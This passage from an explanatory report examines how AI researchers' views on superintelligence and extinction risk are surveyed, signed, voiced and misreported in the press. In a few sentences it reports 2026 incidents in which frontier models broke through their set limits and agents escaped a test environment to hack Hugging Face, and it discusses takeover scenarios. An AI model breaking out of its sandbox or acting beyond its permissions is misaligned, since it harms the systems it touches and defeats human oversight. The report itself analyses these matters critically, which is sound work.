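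Incentives affect every group. Labs need investors, who reward bold promises. An academic who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one PhD student put it, and a lab researcher suspected that academics also fear for their funding. Safety researchers get grants to study catastrophic risks, and ethics researchers get grants to study present harms. It is inconsistent to discount one group's opinion because of its incentives and accept another's at face value.

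Job moves can widen the gap between universities and AI labs even if nobody changes their mind. Lab participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join labs. Suppose five of ten academics at a university expect explosive progress. If three of those five move to labs, the share of believers at the university falls from 50% to 29%, and the labs gain three believers.

Former lab researchers could help separate these explanations. They have seen inside a lab but no longer draw a salary from one, so if information matters most, their views should still resemble those of current lab staff. The four who were interviewed had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research is. A sample of forty might give a useful answer, although some may have left because they disagreed.

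Definitions account for some of the largest differences in risk estimates. A majority of the national-security practitioners put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years below 1%, while the summit's guests answered 25% to a question that combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. Guests who thought mainly about losing control had good reason to give a high number. The practitioners also gave a median chance of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, so the two groups may disagree less than a comparison of 1% with 25% implies.

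Disciplinary habits also contribute to the disagreement. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics treat a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Field's earlier paper uses the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which starts by imagining very advanced systems and allows thought experiments. Someone who takes the engineering approach wants to see a machine resist control before worrying about it, whereas the argument about intermediate goals may be enough for someone who takes the philosophical approach.

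Some of the evidence that engineers ask for has appeared since Field's two studies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents, made public in July and August 2026, in which frontier models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. If engineers were sceptical mainly because they had seen no such failures, a new survey should find them more worried. They will probably regard the incidents as ordinary security bugs if they were sceptical for other reasons.

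## What do signed statements and public warnings show?

Researchers also express their views outside surveys, by signing joint statements, writing essays or resigning in protest. These public acts show that some very well-informed people fear what AI may do. They are weak evidence of how common that fear is, because nobody knows how many researchers would have refused to join in.

### The main statements since 2015

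The five statements below are the best known. The latest is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the US government from employees of AI companies.

| Date | What the signatories endorsed | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research on how to make AI safe and beneficial and avoid its "pitfalls" | Over 150 people at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers |
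| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people in the end, from AI professors to members of the public |
| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | More than 350 people at launch, mostly AI researchers and executives |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 800 people at launch and over 100,000 later, including scientists, politicians and celebrities |
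| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development | 1,171 employees of AI companies at one early count |

None of the signatories had to give a date for human-level AI or a probability of disaster. A signature shows only that someone accepted a particular text, and these texts often make limited claims.

Stuart Russell and Oren Etzioni both signed the 2015 letter, but a year later Etzioni used his poll of AAAI Fellows to argue that experts see no threat. He thought one-sided coverage of the alleged risks was damaging the field's reputation. He could still support more research on safety, so it is a mistake to count his signature as a warning.

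The May 2023 sentence on extinction is just as easy to accept. Daniel, the hypothetical researcher who gives extinction-level outcomes a 10% chance, could sign it. So could a colleague who puts the chance at 1%, since even a small risk to eight billion people may deserve priority. Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all signed it and continued building more powerful models.

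The March 2023 letter called for a specific action, so we can infer more from a signature on it. But anyone could add a name online. Early versions of the list included Yann LeCun, who said he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. Musk signed it and announced his own AI company within four months.

Refusing to sign doesn't imply a lack of worry, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but he refused to sign the March 2023 letter because he thought it asked for far too little.

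Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. So did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The signatures show that the call appeals to people with very different politics, but they can't measure scientific opinion. The call implies that scientists don't yet agree on how to build superintelligence safely.

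People have collected signatures against the warnings too. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter stating that AI is not an existential threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, about as many as signed *Pacing the Frontier* in its first two weeks. A writer can therefore cite a long list of names to support either the claim that many experts fear AI or the claim that many do not.

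### What share of the companies' staff signed "Pacing the Frontier"?

*Pacing the Frontier* is unusual because all its signatories work in the industry, so it should be possible to work out what share of the staff signed. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list on 28 July, the day the statement came out. It listed 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The company totals include 267 people (24% of all signatories) who signed anonymously, giving only an employer.

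The list doesn't give company headcounts, so any estimate of the share of employees who signed depends on assumptions. In Anthropic's own August survey, Sacher and colleagues got answers from 1,334 employees, so the company had at least that many, and at most about 40% (533 / 1,334) signed on the first day. If half of the staff answered the survey, Anthropic had about 2,700 employees and about 20% signed. If a quarter answered, it had about 5,300 and about 10% signed.

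OpenAI's 330 signatories would be 8% of a staff of 4,000 or 4% of a staff of 8,000. The 191 signatories from Google's parent company, Alphabet, are about 0.1% of the roughly 183,000 people it employed at the end of 2024, but that comparison is unfair because most of those employees have nothing to do with frontier AI. If 6,000 do, the share is about 3%.

So most employees at each company probably did not sign, at least on the first day. Some may not have heard of the statement yet. Others may have feared trouble at work, thought the text too weak, disliked the idea of involving the US government, or seen no danger. If 20% of Anthropic's staff signed, the share who agreed with the text could be anywhere from about 20% to 100%. By 12 August the list had grown to 1,376 names, according to Deseret News (2026), only about a fifth more than on the first day.

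The signatories are also employees, and not all of them are researchers. They include a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive who sells to the public sector, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The leaders' support matters a great deal for policy, because they decide what their companies build. It may also have made signing easier for their staff, since an Anthropic employee took little risk by adding a name below Amodei's.

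The signatories say that AI could improve so fast that people lose the ability to understand or control it, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to help develop the technical and political tools for doing so. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, although Deseret News described their request that way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

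Some signatories want much more than they requested in the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to make it widely known that coordination might become necessary. Shengjia Zhao of Meta was more direct than the statement about AI surpassing people, writing that the labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

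A survey can separate these views by asking about each one. In the survey that Sandle reported, a majority favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which went well beyond what *Pacing the Frontier* requested.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He believed Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it thought itself the only responsible lab (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*).

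Coxon is a good source on what his colleagues believe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, within days of his announcement. One of them, Anna Wang, who has worked at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called his fear "a common sentiment" among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI shared the general worry but said he did not know how likely literal extinction was. But nine people who chose to speak up can't show how common the belief is among thousands of employees, and "could kill us all" is consistent with a probability of either 1% or 50%. A confidential poll of staff at several labs would answer the question much better.

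Four better-known researchers gave numbers that autumn:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon within hours, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind spoke in a video for the safety nonprofit Palisade Research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
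- Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote an essay for *TIME*, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).
- Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, gave the year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, 2026). He had just joined OpenAI's board. His estimate for the coming year comes from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

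| Researcher | Outcome | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | over 10% | within ten years |
| Nanda | Human extinction | at least 10% | no date reported |
| Irving | Everyone dies | about 50% | no date, but the next 2 to 10 years decide it |
| Christiano | AI takeover | about 10% | next year |

Three of the four numbers are close to 10%, but they describe different events over different periods. Hubinger's estimate is much higher than is typical even among specialists. In June, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated that, assuming rapid progress, there was a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger put the chance of a much worse disaster at more than twice that, over a period less than half as long. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television.

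Irving's 50% is even higher, but he writes that he is "not claiming precision". He chose even odds because researchers have not settled several basic questions about how AI will behave. He wants a pause now because he expects no answers until it is too late to change course.

Uncertainty is a good reason to act carefully, but it doesn't by itself justify a 50% estimate of the risk. Suppose three independent questions are each as uncertain as a coin flip. If humanity dies only when all three turn out badly, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If a single bad outcome is enough to kill everyone, the risk is 1 − 0.125 = 87.5%. Anyone defending a number near the middle has to explain how the questions combine.

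Christiano's warning is more about people losing control than about people dying. Wells (2026) quotes his opening statement in *Driverless* that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots", as people do today, and that nobody could stop them any more than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

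Christiano also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires such a system, and both estimates assume the same pace of progress, the chance of a takeover given that the system exists is roughly 10% / 33%, or 30%. Someone who accepts the 30% but thinks such a system has only a 1% chance of arriving within a year would put next year's risk at 0.3%. Much of the disagreement with Christiano about the coming year could therefore be about how fast AI will progress.

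### What sceptics said in the same months

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" security for the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to.

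Both sides could accept that last point, since many worried researchers fear an AI that pursues its assigned task by means nobody wanted. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can keep building barriers strong enough for more capable agents. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", whereas Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with what people want.

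Gary Marcus made a different objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted him as a credible source on what lab staff think. But he argued that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on war or how the world works. He added that even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted power, someone would still have to explain how it could kill every human, and that he has never seen a convincing explanation.

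That is a good argument against confident predictions of extinction, since people live almost everywhere and would fight back. It is weaker against Christiano's scenario, in which machines take control and many people survive. Marcus also expects AI to become superintelligent eventually, so a reporter could count him among the scientists who believe AI will surpass human intelligence, even though he thinks the talk of doom is absurd.

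Others reject how the debate is framed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that journalists have let the industry set the terms of the discussion because they assume the people who make the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who has criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

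The psychologist Steven Pinker also published arguments that AI might not be so dangerous, in a public dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander, who replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). Scientists on a United Nations AI panel warned in September against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026). Someone can object to alarming language and still think there is some risk, so this warning should not be read as a denial of the danger.

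### What Yoshua Bengio's change of mind proves

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. In early 2022 he criticised a newspaper article that gave dates for AI to overtake the human brain. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (Bengio) that there was "no consensus among AI researchers" about the pace of future progress and no scientific basis for predicting it. He distrusted such predictions more when they seemed more precise.

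He was already confident that people could build machines smarter than themselves. He reasoned that the brain is a machine and that computers can have more data and memory. He was unsure whether AI could become wildly more intelligent than people. He also wanted stricter laws, but the dangers he named, such as killer drones and biased software, came from people.

About a year later, after ChatGPT came out, he signed the call for a pause and the statement on extinction. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI might be two decades away, or only a few years. He has since become one of the most prominent people warning that humans could lose control of AI.

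Bengio's change of mind is better evidence than a new warning from someone who has been worried for twenty years. Yudkowsky would probably have raised the alarm in 2023 whatever ChatGPT could do. Bengio had publicly mocked confident forecasts, so something must have persuaded him to take short timelines seriously. He understands the technology as well as anyone, and he worked at a university, so he had no AI company to promote.

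But it's still one person's judgement. LeCun had won the same award, had comparable expertise and saw the same models, and he was not persuaded. Famous converts are a biased sample of people who change their minds. If thirty researchers become more worried and thirty become less worried, average opinion may not have moved, but journalists will interview the first thirty more. Questioning the same people twice, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel, is a better way to detect a real shift.

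Bengio found no consensus in 2022, and his later change of mind did not create one either. He could be right about the danger even if many of his colleagues still disagree with him.

### Do insiders gain from such warnings?

Critics suspect that AI companies warn of extinction because it's good for business. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the warning doubles as an advertisement, since a product that could destroy humanity must be very powerful. Marcus thinks investors put in billions more whenever people in the field talk of doom. Others suspect the companies of distracting the public from present harms, or of wanting rules that only large firms could afford to follow.

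Critics are also suspicious of the companies because of their lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that tech firms often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. That is a serious charge against OpenAI's leadership, but opposing audits doesn't fit the theory that the company wants strict rules to keep out competitors.

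Alexander replied to the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He points out that in 2013, years before he had an AI company, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Amodei therefore probably didn't invent the fear as a sales pitch, though his company may still benefit from the warning even if he believes it.

LeCun thinks the fear is baseless, but he also doubts that it helps companies sell anything, calling talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Anthropic planned to tell prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Critics could call that hype too, but companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either hype or real concern.

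The charge is much less convincing against people who gave up money or a job. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit in autumn 2026 because the company's "culture is broken", according to *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026).

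Resigning is good evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right, since people have sacrificed far more for false beliefs. It can also bring rewards. Coxon became famous within two days, and Marcus estimates that groups worried about AI doom have raised close to a billion dollars, some of which pays for jobs. But someone with millions in company shares would probably still lose more than they gained by resigning.

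Those who stay at the labs have reason to speak cautiously because they depend on their employer. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak more mildly in the press than in private. If so, people inside the labs may understate their beliefs in public. Christiano is harder to fit into either explanation, because he sits on OpenAI's board but wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

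Alexander's other main argument is that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, whose results are now out. It had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, these respondents could have answered 0%. The survey shows that concern extends well beyond people with AI products to sell, but it doesn't prove that academics are as worried as lab staff, because it did not single out the frontier labs.

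## How is "many scientists believe" used in public argument?

Most people learn about the surveys from speeches or headlines rather than by reading them. The phrase "many scientists believe" is convenient for anyone arguing a case because it sounds like a finding but is so vague that hardly any survey result could prove it wrong.

### A large number or a large share?

Much of the trouble comes from the word "many", which can refer to a large number or a large share. Linguists call these meanings "cardinal" and "proportional". In *One many, many readings* (2016), the linguist Doris Penka gives the example "Tom has many toys", which is true if he has a large number of toys. "John read many of the books on the reading list" is about a share, so ten books would be many if the list had twelve, but few if it had three hundred. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Two types of quantifiers* describes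 "many" as ambiguous between the two.

Suppose a field has *N* researchers and *B* of them believe something. "Many researchers believe it" can mean either of these:

- cardinal: *B* is above some number
- proportional: *B* / *N* is above some fraction

The speaker rarely gives the number or the fraction, so the listener has to guess.

In the UCL survey, which drew its sample from a list of 165,226 authors, 3.4% of the answers named existential risk as the main worry. If the same share of the whole list felt that way, it would come to about 5,600 people. It would then be true both that "many AI researchers worry about extinction more than anything else", judging by the count, and that "hardly any do", judging by the share.

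Penka also describes a third reading of "many". The usual example, from the logician Dag Westerståhl, is "Many Scandinavians have won the Nobel Prize in Literature". Hardly any Scandinavians have won it, but the sentence sounds true because a surprisingly large share of the winners are Scandinavian. "Many AI scientists have warned of extinction" can mislead in the same way. Readers who notice that most of the famous warnings came from AI scientists may conclude that most AI scientists give such warnings.

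Linguists disagree about whether "many" has several meanings. Penka argues that it has one, and that sentence structure and emphasis produce the different readings. In either case, listeners have to guess which reading the speaker intends.

If a critic challenges a politician who has said "many scientists believe", the politician can successfully defend the phrase by listing fifty scientists, because fifty is a large number of people. The audience may still think that scientists largely agree. The politician need not be dishonest, and may never have noticed the difference between a large number of scientists and general agreement among them.

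A speaker who knows that most researchers agree will usually say "most", so a careful listener can take "many" as a hint that fewer than half agree or that the speaker doesn't know the share.

Wikipedia's editors call such phrases "weasel words", and their style guide warns against "many scholars state" and "experts declare" unless the article or its source backs them up. In *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels* (2009), Viola Ganter and Michael Strube trained software to spot vague language, using sentences that editors had tagged as containing weasel words. One pattern they found was a subject with no definite number, such as "some people", "experts" or "many".

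### Three sentences from the worried side

In *We Aren't Sure If Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind*, a *Discover* magazine article, Hurt (2022) wrote that "despite a lack of consensus on the subject, many scientists" had "warned of its potential dangers". This is accurate, and the opening phrase makes clear that "many" does not mean "nearly all". Quoting the sentence without that phrase makes the claim much stronger. The only scientist named is Stephen Hawking, a physicist, so "scientists" here includes people who do not work on AI.

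Hurt is less careful about surveys in the same article, and attributes a more dramatic forecast to researchers than they gave. Hurt reports that "a significant chunk" of them see at least a 50% chance that people alive today will witness the "singularity", the point when technology irreversibly surpasses the human mind. The claim is based on a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers about machines that outperform people at every task. When AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than people within two years of that, the median answer was only 10%.

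In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Alex Turner wrote that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone", according to Zeteo. Turner had worked among these researchers at Google DeepMind until June, so his statement is good evidence that there are many of them, but he didn't say what share of researchers believe this or give a probability.

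Turner was talking about researchers who are building the technology they fear, which in practice means people at frontier labs. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* attributed the claim to him as one about "many AI researchers". That phrase covers the whole profession, including a doctoral student who trains software to count cells under a microscope and has no reason to fear that software.

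Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, cited the same warnings. He wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future, according to the news site Common Dreams. He left out even "many", so the sentence sounds as if it covers everyone who builds AI, but Yann LeCun builds AI and rejects the claim. The word "admit" also makes a disputed opinion sound like a confession of fact.

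A day later Sanders warned of what could happen "once advanced AI surpasses human intelligence". The word "once" presupposes that it will, although researchers disagree about this.

William Lawrence, a candidate for the US House from Michigan, made a similar case without citing how many experts agreed. He said he couldn't see the future, but that even a 5% chance of an AI-enabled bioweapon, dictatorship or economic collapse would be too much. A critic can still dispute the 5%, or the pause that Lawrence wants. But finding that most scientists disagree with him wouldn't refute his argument, because it is about the size of a risk and what to do about it.

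### Headlines that give "AI researchers" one view

Chivers reported Coxon's resignation under the headline "AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'". The article opens with one researcher who had quit.

A plural without a number is even vaguer than "many". People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" as true, although only a small minority of mosquitoes do. "AI researchers say" is just as hard to refute, because two researchers are enough to make it true, but a reader is more likely to think of the profession as a whole.

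Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) began with "AI researchers" who had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within ten years. "Non-zero" covers even a one-in-a-billion chance, and "acknowledged" has the same problem as "admit". Writing "some AI researchers" would have helped. Brown (2026) covered the same warnings for a television station in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, and readers can at least tell from "some" that others may disagree.

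### Sceptics do it too

The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts that question and reported that "three out of five said no". Someone could restate this as "most experts say AI poses no existential risk", which would be true of the five experts asked.

A majority of "no" answers from five experts is almost no evidence of what experts in general think. If only 30% of experts would answer "no", an editor who picked five at random would still get at least three "no" answers about one time in six. Editors also don't pick at random, because they usually want a lively mix of views. The question also allows only a yes or a no, so an expert who sees a 2% chance of extinction could reasonably give either answer.

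Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more serious error about the UCL survey. It treats the people who named existential risk as their main worry as the only people who worry about it, but the survey asked for one worry and did not ask who worries about extinction at all.

The article contains evidence against its own headline. It quotes the question correctly, cites another survey in which nearly four in five respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and notes that someone can take such risks seriously and still rank them below misinformation. However, it describes the 3% as a share of "the people actually building the systems", when most respondents were academics.

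The survey team made the misreading easier. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that only 3% "prioritise" existential risks, which is fair. But Karanam, a member of the team, asked in the title of an article whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, and answered "Our survey suggests not". Someone who reads only that title will wrongly remember that researchers aren't concerned.

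### How a median of 5% changed in retelling

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the results came out in January 2024, Scientific American noted that the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

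The wording varied more than that suggests. The table below compares five versions, including those from Semafor, Gizmodo (*Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*) and Felton (2024, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*).

| Version | What it asserts | Does it match the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| "Half of respondents predicted a probability of 5 percent or more" (Scientific American) | The middle answer was 5% | Yes |
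| "Overall, they put the odds at around five percent" (Felton) | Researchers share an estimate of about 5% | Misleading, because the mean of the same answers was 16% |
| "A majority thought there was a 5% chance" (Semafor) | More than half answered 5% | False, because more than half answered 5% *or more* |
| "There's a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" (Gizmodo) | The risk from losing control of AI is 5% | False, because the median was 10% when the question named loss of control |
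| "Only around 5% felt there was a high chance" (another outlet) | One researcher in twenty is very worried | False, because 5% was a probability and not a share of people |

The survey shows that a typical researcher sees a small chance of disaster, but the last version suggests that a small group of researchers see a large chance and everyone else is unconcerned. On the same question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

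Semafor also reported that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". That figure counts only respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Semafor understated the agreement, because someone who gave it a 2% chance also thinks it could happen. At least 64% of respondents gave it some probability.

Only Scientific American's version in the table includes the detail that these were the people who replied, although Semafor's "a majority" clearly refers to survey respondents. Most versions also omit the "similarly permanent and severe" loss of power, which someone could fear without expecting anyone to die.

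People worried about AI have also overstated the series' figures. A popular slogan in 2023 was that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. It came from the 2022 survey, in which 17% of the people contacted took part, and only some of those were asked the question that produced the 10% figure. An accurate version would begin with "half of the respondents who were asked about losing control of AI".

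### How "could" became a deadline

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting that other people think this is possible.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers supported him in different terms. Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", but said the risk from present models is low, so his warning concerns future models. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that this could happen in the next few years.

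Journalists soon mixed up the speakers, dates and degrees of certainty:

- Axios opened its report with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's date, and Hubinger had given a longer period.
- Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made the opposite swap and gave Hubinger's date to Coxon. Coxon had trained models and was not a safety researcher.
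- Novara Media put "within a decade" inside quotation marks in its headline, as if Coxon had written it.
- The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) dropped "could" from its headline, which has top researchers warning that "Humanity Faces Doom".
- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly and then restated his estimate as a chance of more than 10% that AI will destroy us by 2030.

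Shendruk's error is large. It puts the same 10% risk into less than half the time, which more than doubles the risk per year. Shendruk was arguing that such numbers are hunches that readers should ignore, and the error makes them easier to dismiss.

Some retellings weakened the warning. Coxon had written "the people building AI" and "kill us all", while PBS attributed the belief to "some working on AI development" and mentioned only a possible threat to human life. PBS's "some" is easier to defend than Coxon's unqualified wording.

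In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recast the warning as a threat by the company. The posts came from a man who had just left Anthropic and from employees who described their own beliefs and fears. A reader can think Anthropic is behaving recklessly and still recognize that these posts were warnings rather than threats.

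The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) explains in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that anyone predicting extinction by 2030 needs separate arguments that AI will have dangerous abilities, that somebody will deploy the system, that the safeguards will fail, and that the system will succeed in killing everyone, all before the deadline. He asks editors to keep words like "could" in their headlines and to explain near the top whether a claim rests on an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical scenario.

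A headline can attribute a forecast accurately without becoming less alarming. The headline at Fox Business attributed the forecast that AI could "kill all humans" to a single Anthropic researcher, and gave both his probability (more than 10%) and his time span (ten years).

### Does it matter what people think scientists think?

Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of telling people that scientists agree about climate change. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* reports their experiment with 1,104 Americans. After some of them read that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, their estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points.

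The researchers called perceived scientific agreement a "gateway belief". In their model, learning that scientists agree makes people more convinced that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, which in turn makes them more supportive of public action.

In *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017), Yale law professor Dan Kahan reanalysed the data. He found that people who had read the message did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The data could therefore show that people who raised their estimate of the consensus also tended to change their other views, without showing that the message had much effect on those views.

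A larger experiment partly supports both positions. Bojana Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the climate consensus message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message clearly corrected people's estimates of the consensus and slightly strengthened their belief in climate change, but it had no direct effect on their support for public action.

AI has no consensus figure like the 97% cited for climate. But if the climate results carry over, "many scientists believe" could still give people a wrong idea of how far researchers agree, even if it changes few votes. An experiment could measure this by showing one group the phrase and another a survey percentage, then asking both what share of AI researchers they think hold the view. If the first group guessed 80%, the phrase would be misleading people, even if speakers didn't intend it to.

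*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens the common complaint that alarming headlines distract from present harms, though it doesn't excuse inaccurate headlines.

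### How the International AI Safety Report puts it

More than 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. Its wording had to be acceptable to researchers with very different views.

The first edition, from January 2025, divided expert opinion on losing control of AI into three camps. Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. According to Davila Montenegro's summary, the February 2026 edition also describes wide disagreement about the likelihood and important gaps in the evidence. It treats the timing and nature of the risk as uncertain, but recognises that preparation may need to begin early.

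A speaker could truthfully say "many scientists" of any one of the three camps and leave out the other two. The report's wording makes that harder. It also separates what experts believe from what governments should do, since someone can favour early preparation without thinking disaster is likely.

But a list of camps doesn't show how many researchers are in each. A writer needs a survey to show whether half the field or only a handful of people find loss of control implausible.

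### Sentences that could replace it

A writer who wants to use "many scientists believe AI will surpass human intelligence and endanger humanity" has to decide which part to defend. These versions name the group, the share or estimate, the claim, the date and the survey:

- **Whether it will happen:** "In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work."
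- **When:** "Researchers who had published at leading AI venues told AI Impacts in October 2023 when machines might do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others, asked about every occupation, reached 50% only in 2116."
- **How dangerous:** "In the same survey, 58% of the 2,704 researchers who answered saw at least a 5% chance that such machines, if built, would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 15% of those contacted took part."
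- **For a sceptic:** "When University College London asked AI researchers in summer 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI, about 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk."
- **For a report of one person's view:** "Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, says many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. He did not estimate how many."

A headline has less room, but it can still give the survey's figures in fourteen words, as in "Half of AI researchers in 2023 survey put extinction-level risk at 5% or more."

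## How far can expert forecasts of AI be trusted?

When recent forecasts of AI have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated its progress. This doesn't mean that forecasters' estimates of catastrophe are also too low, or that the people who predicted progress best are the best judges of danger, because someone can be good at predicting test scores without knowing anything special about human extinction.

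### "About twenty years away"

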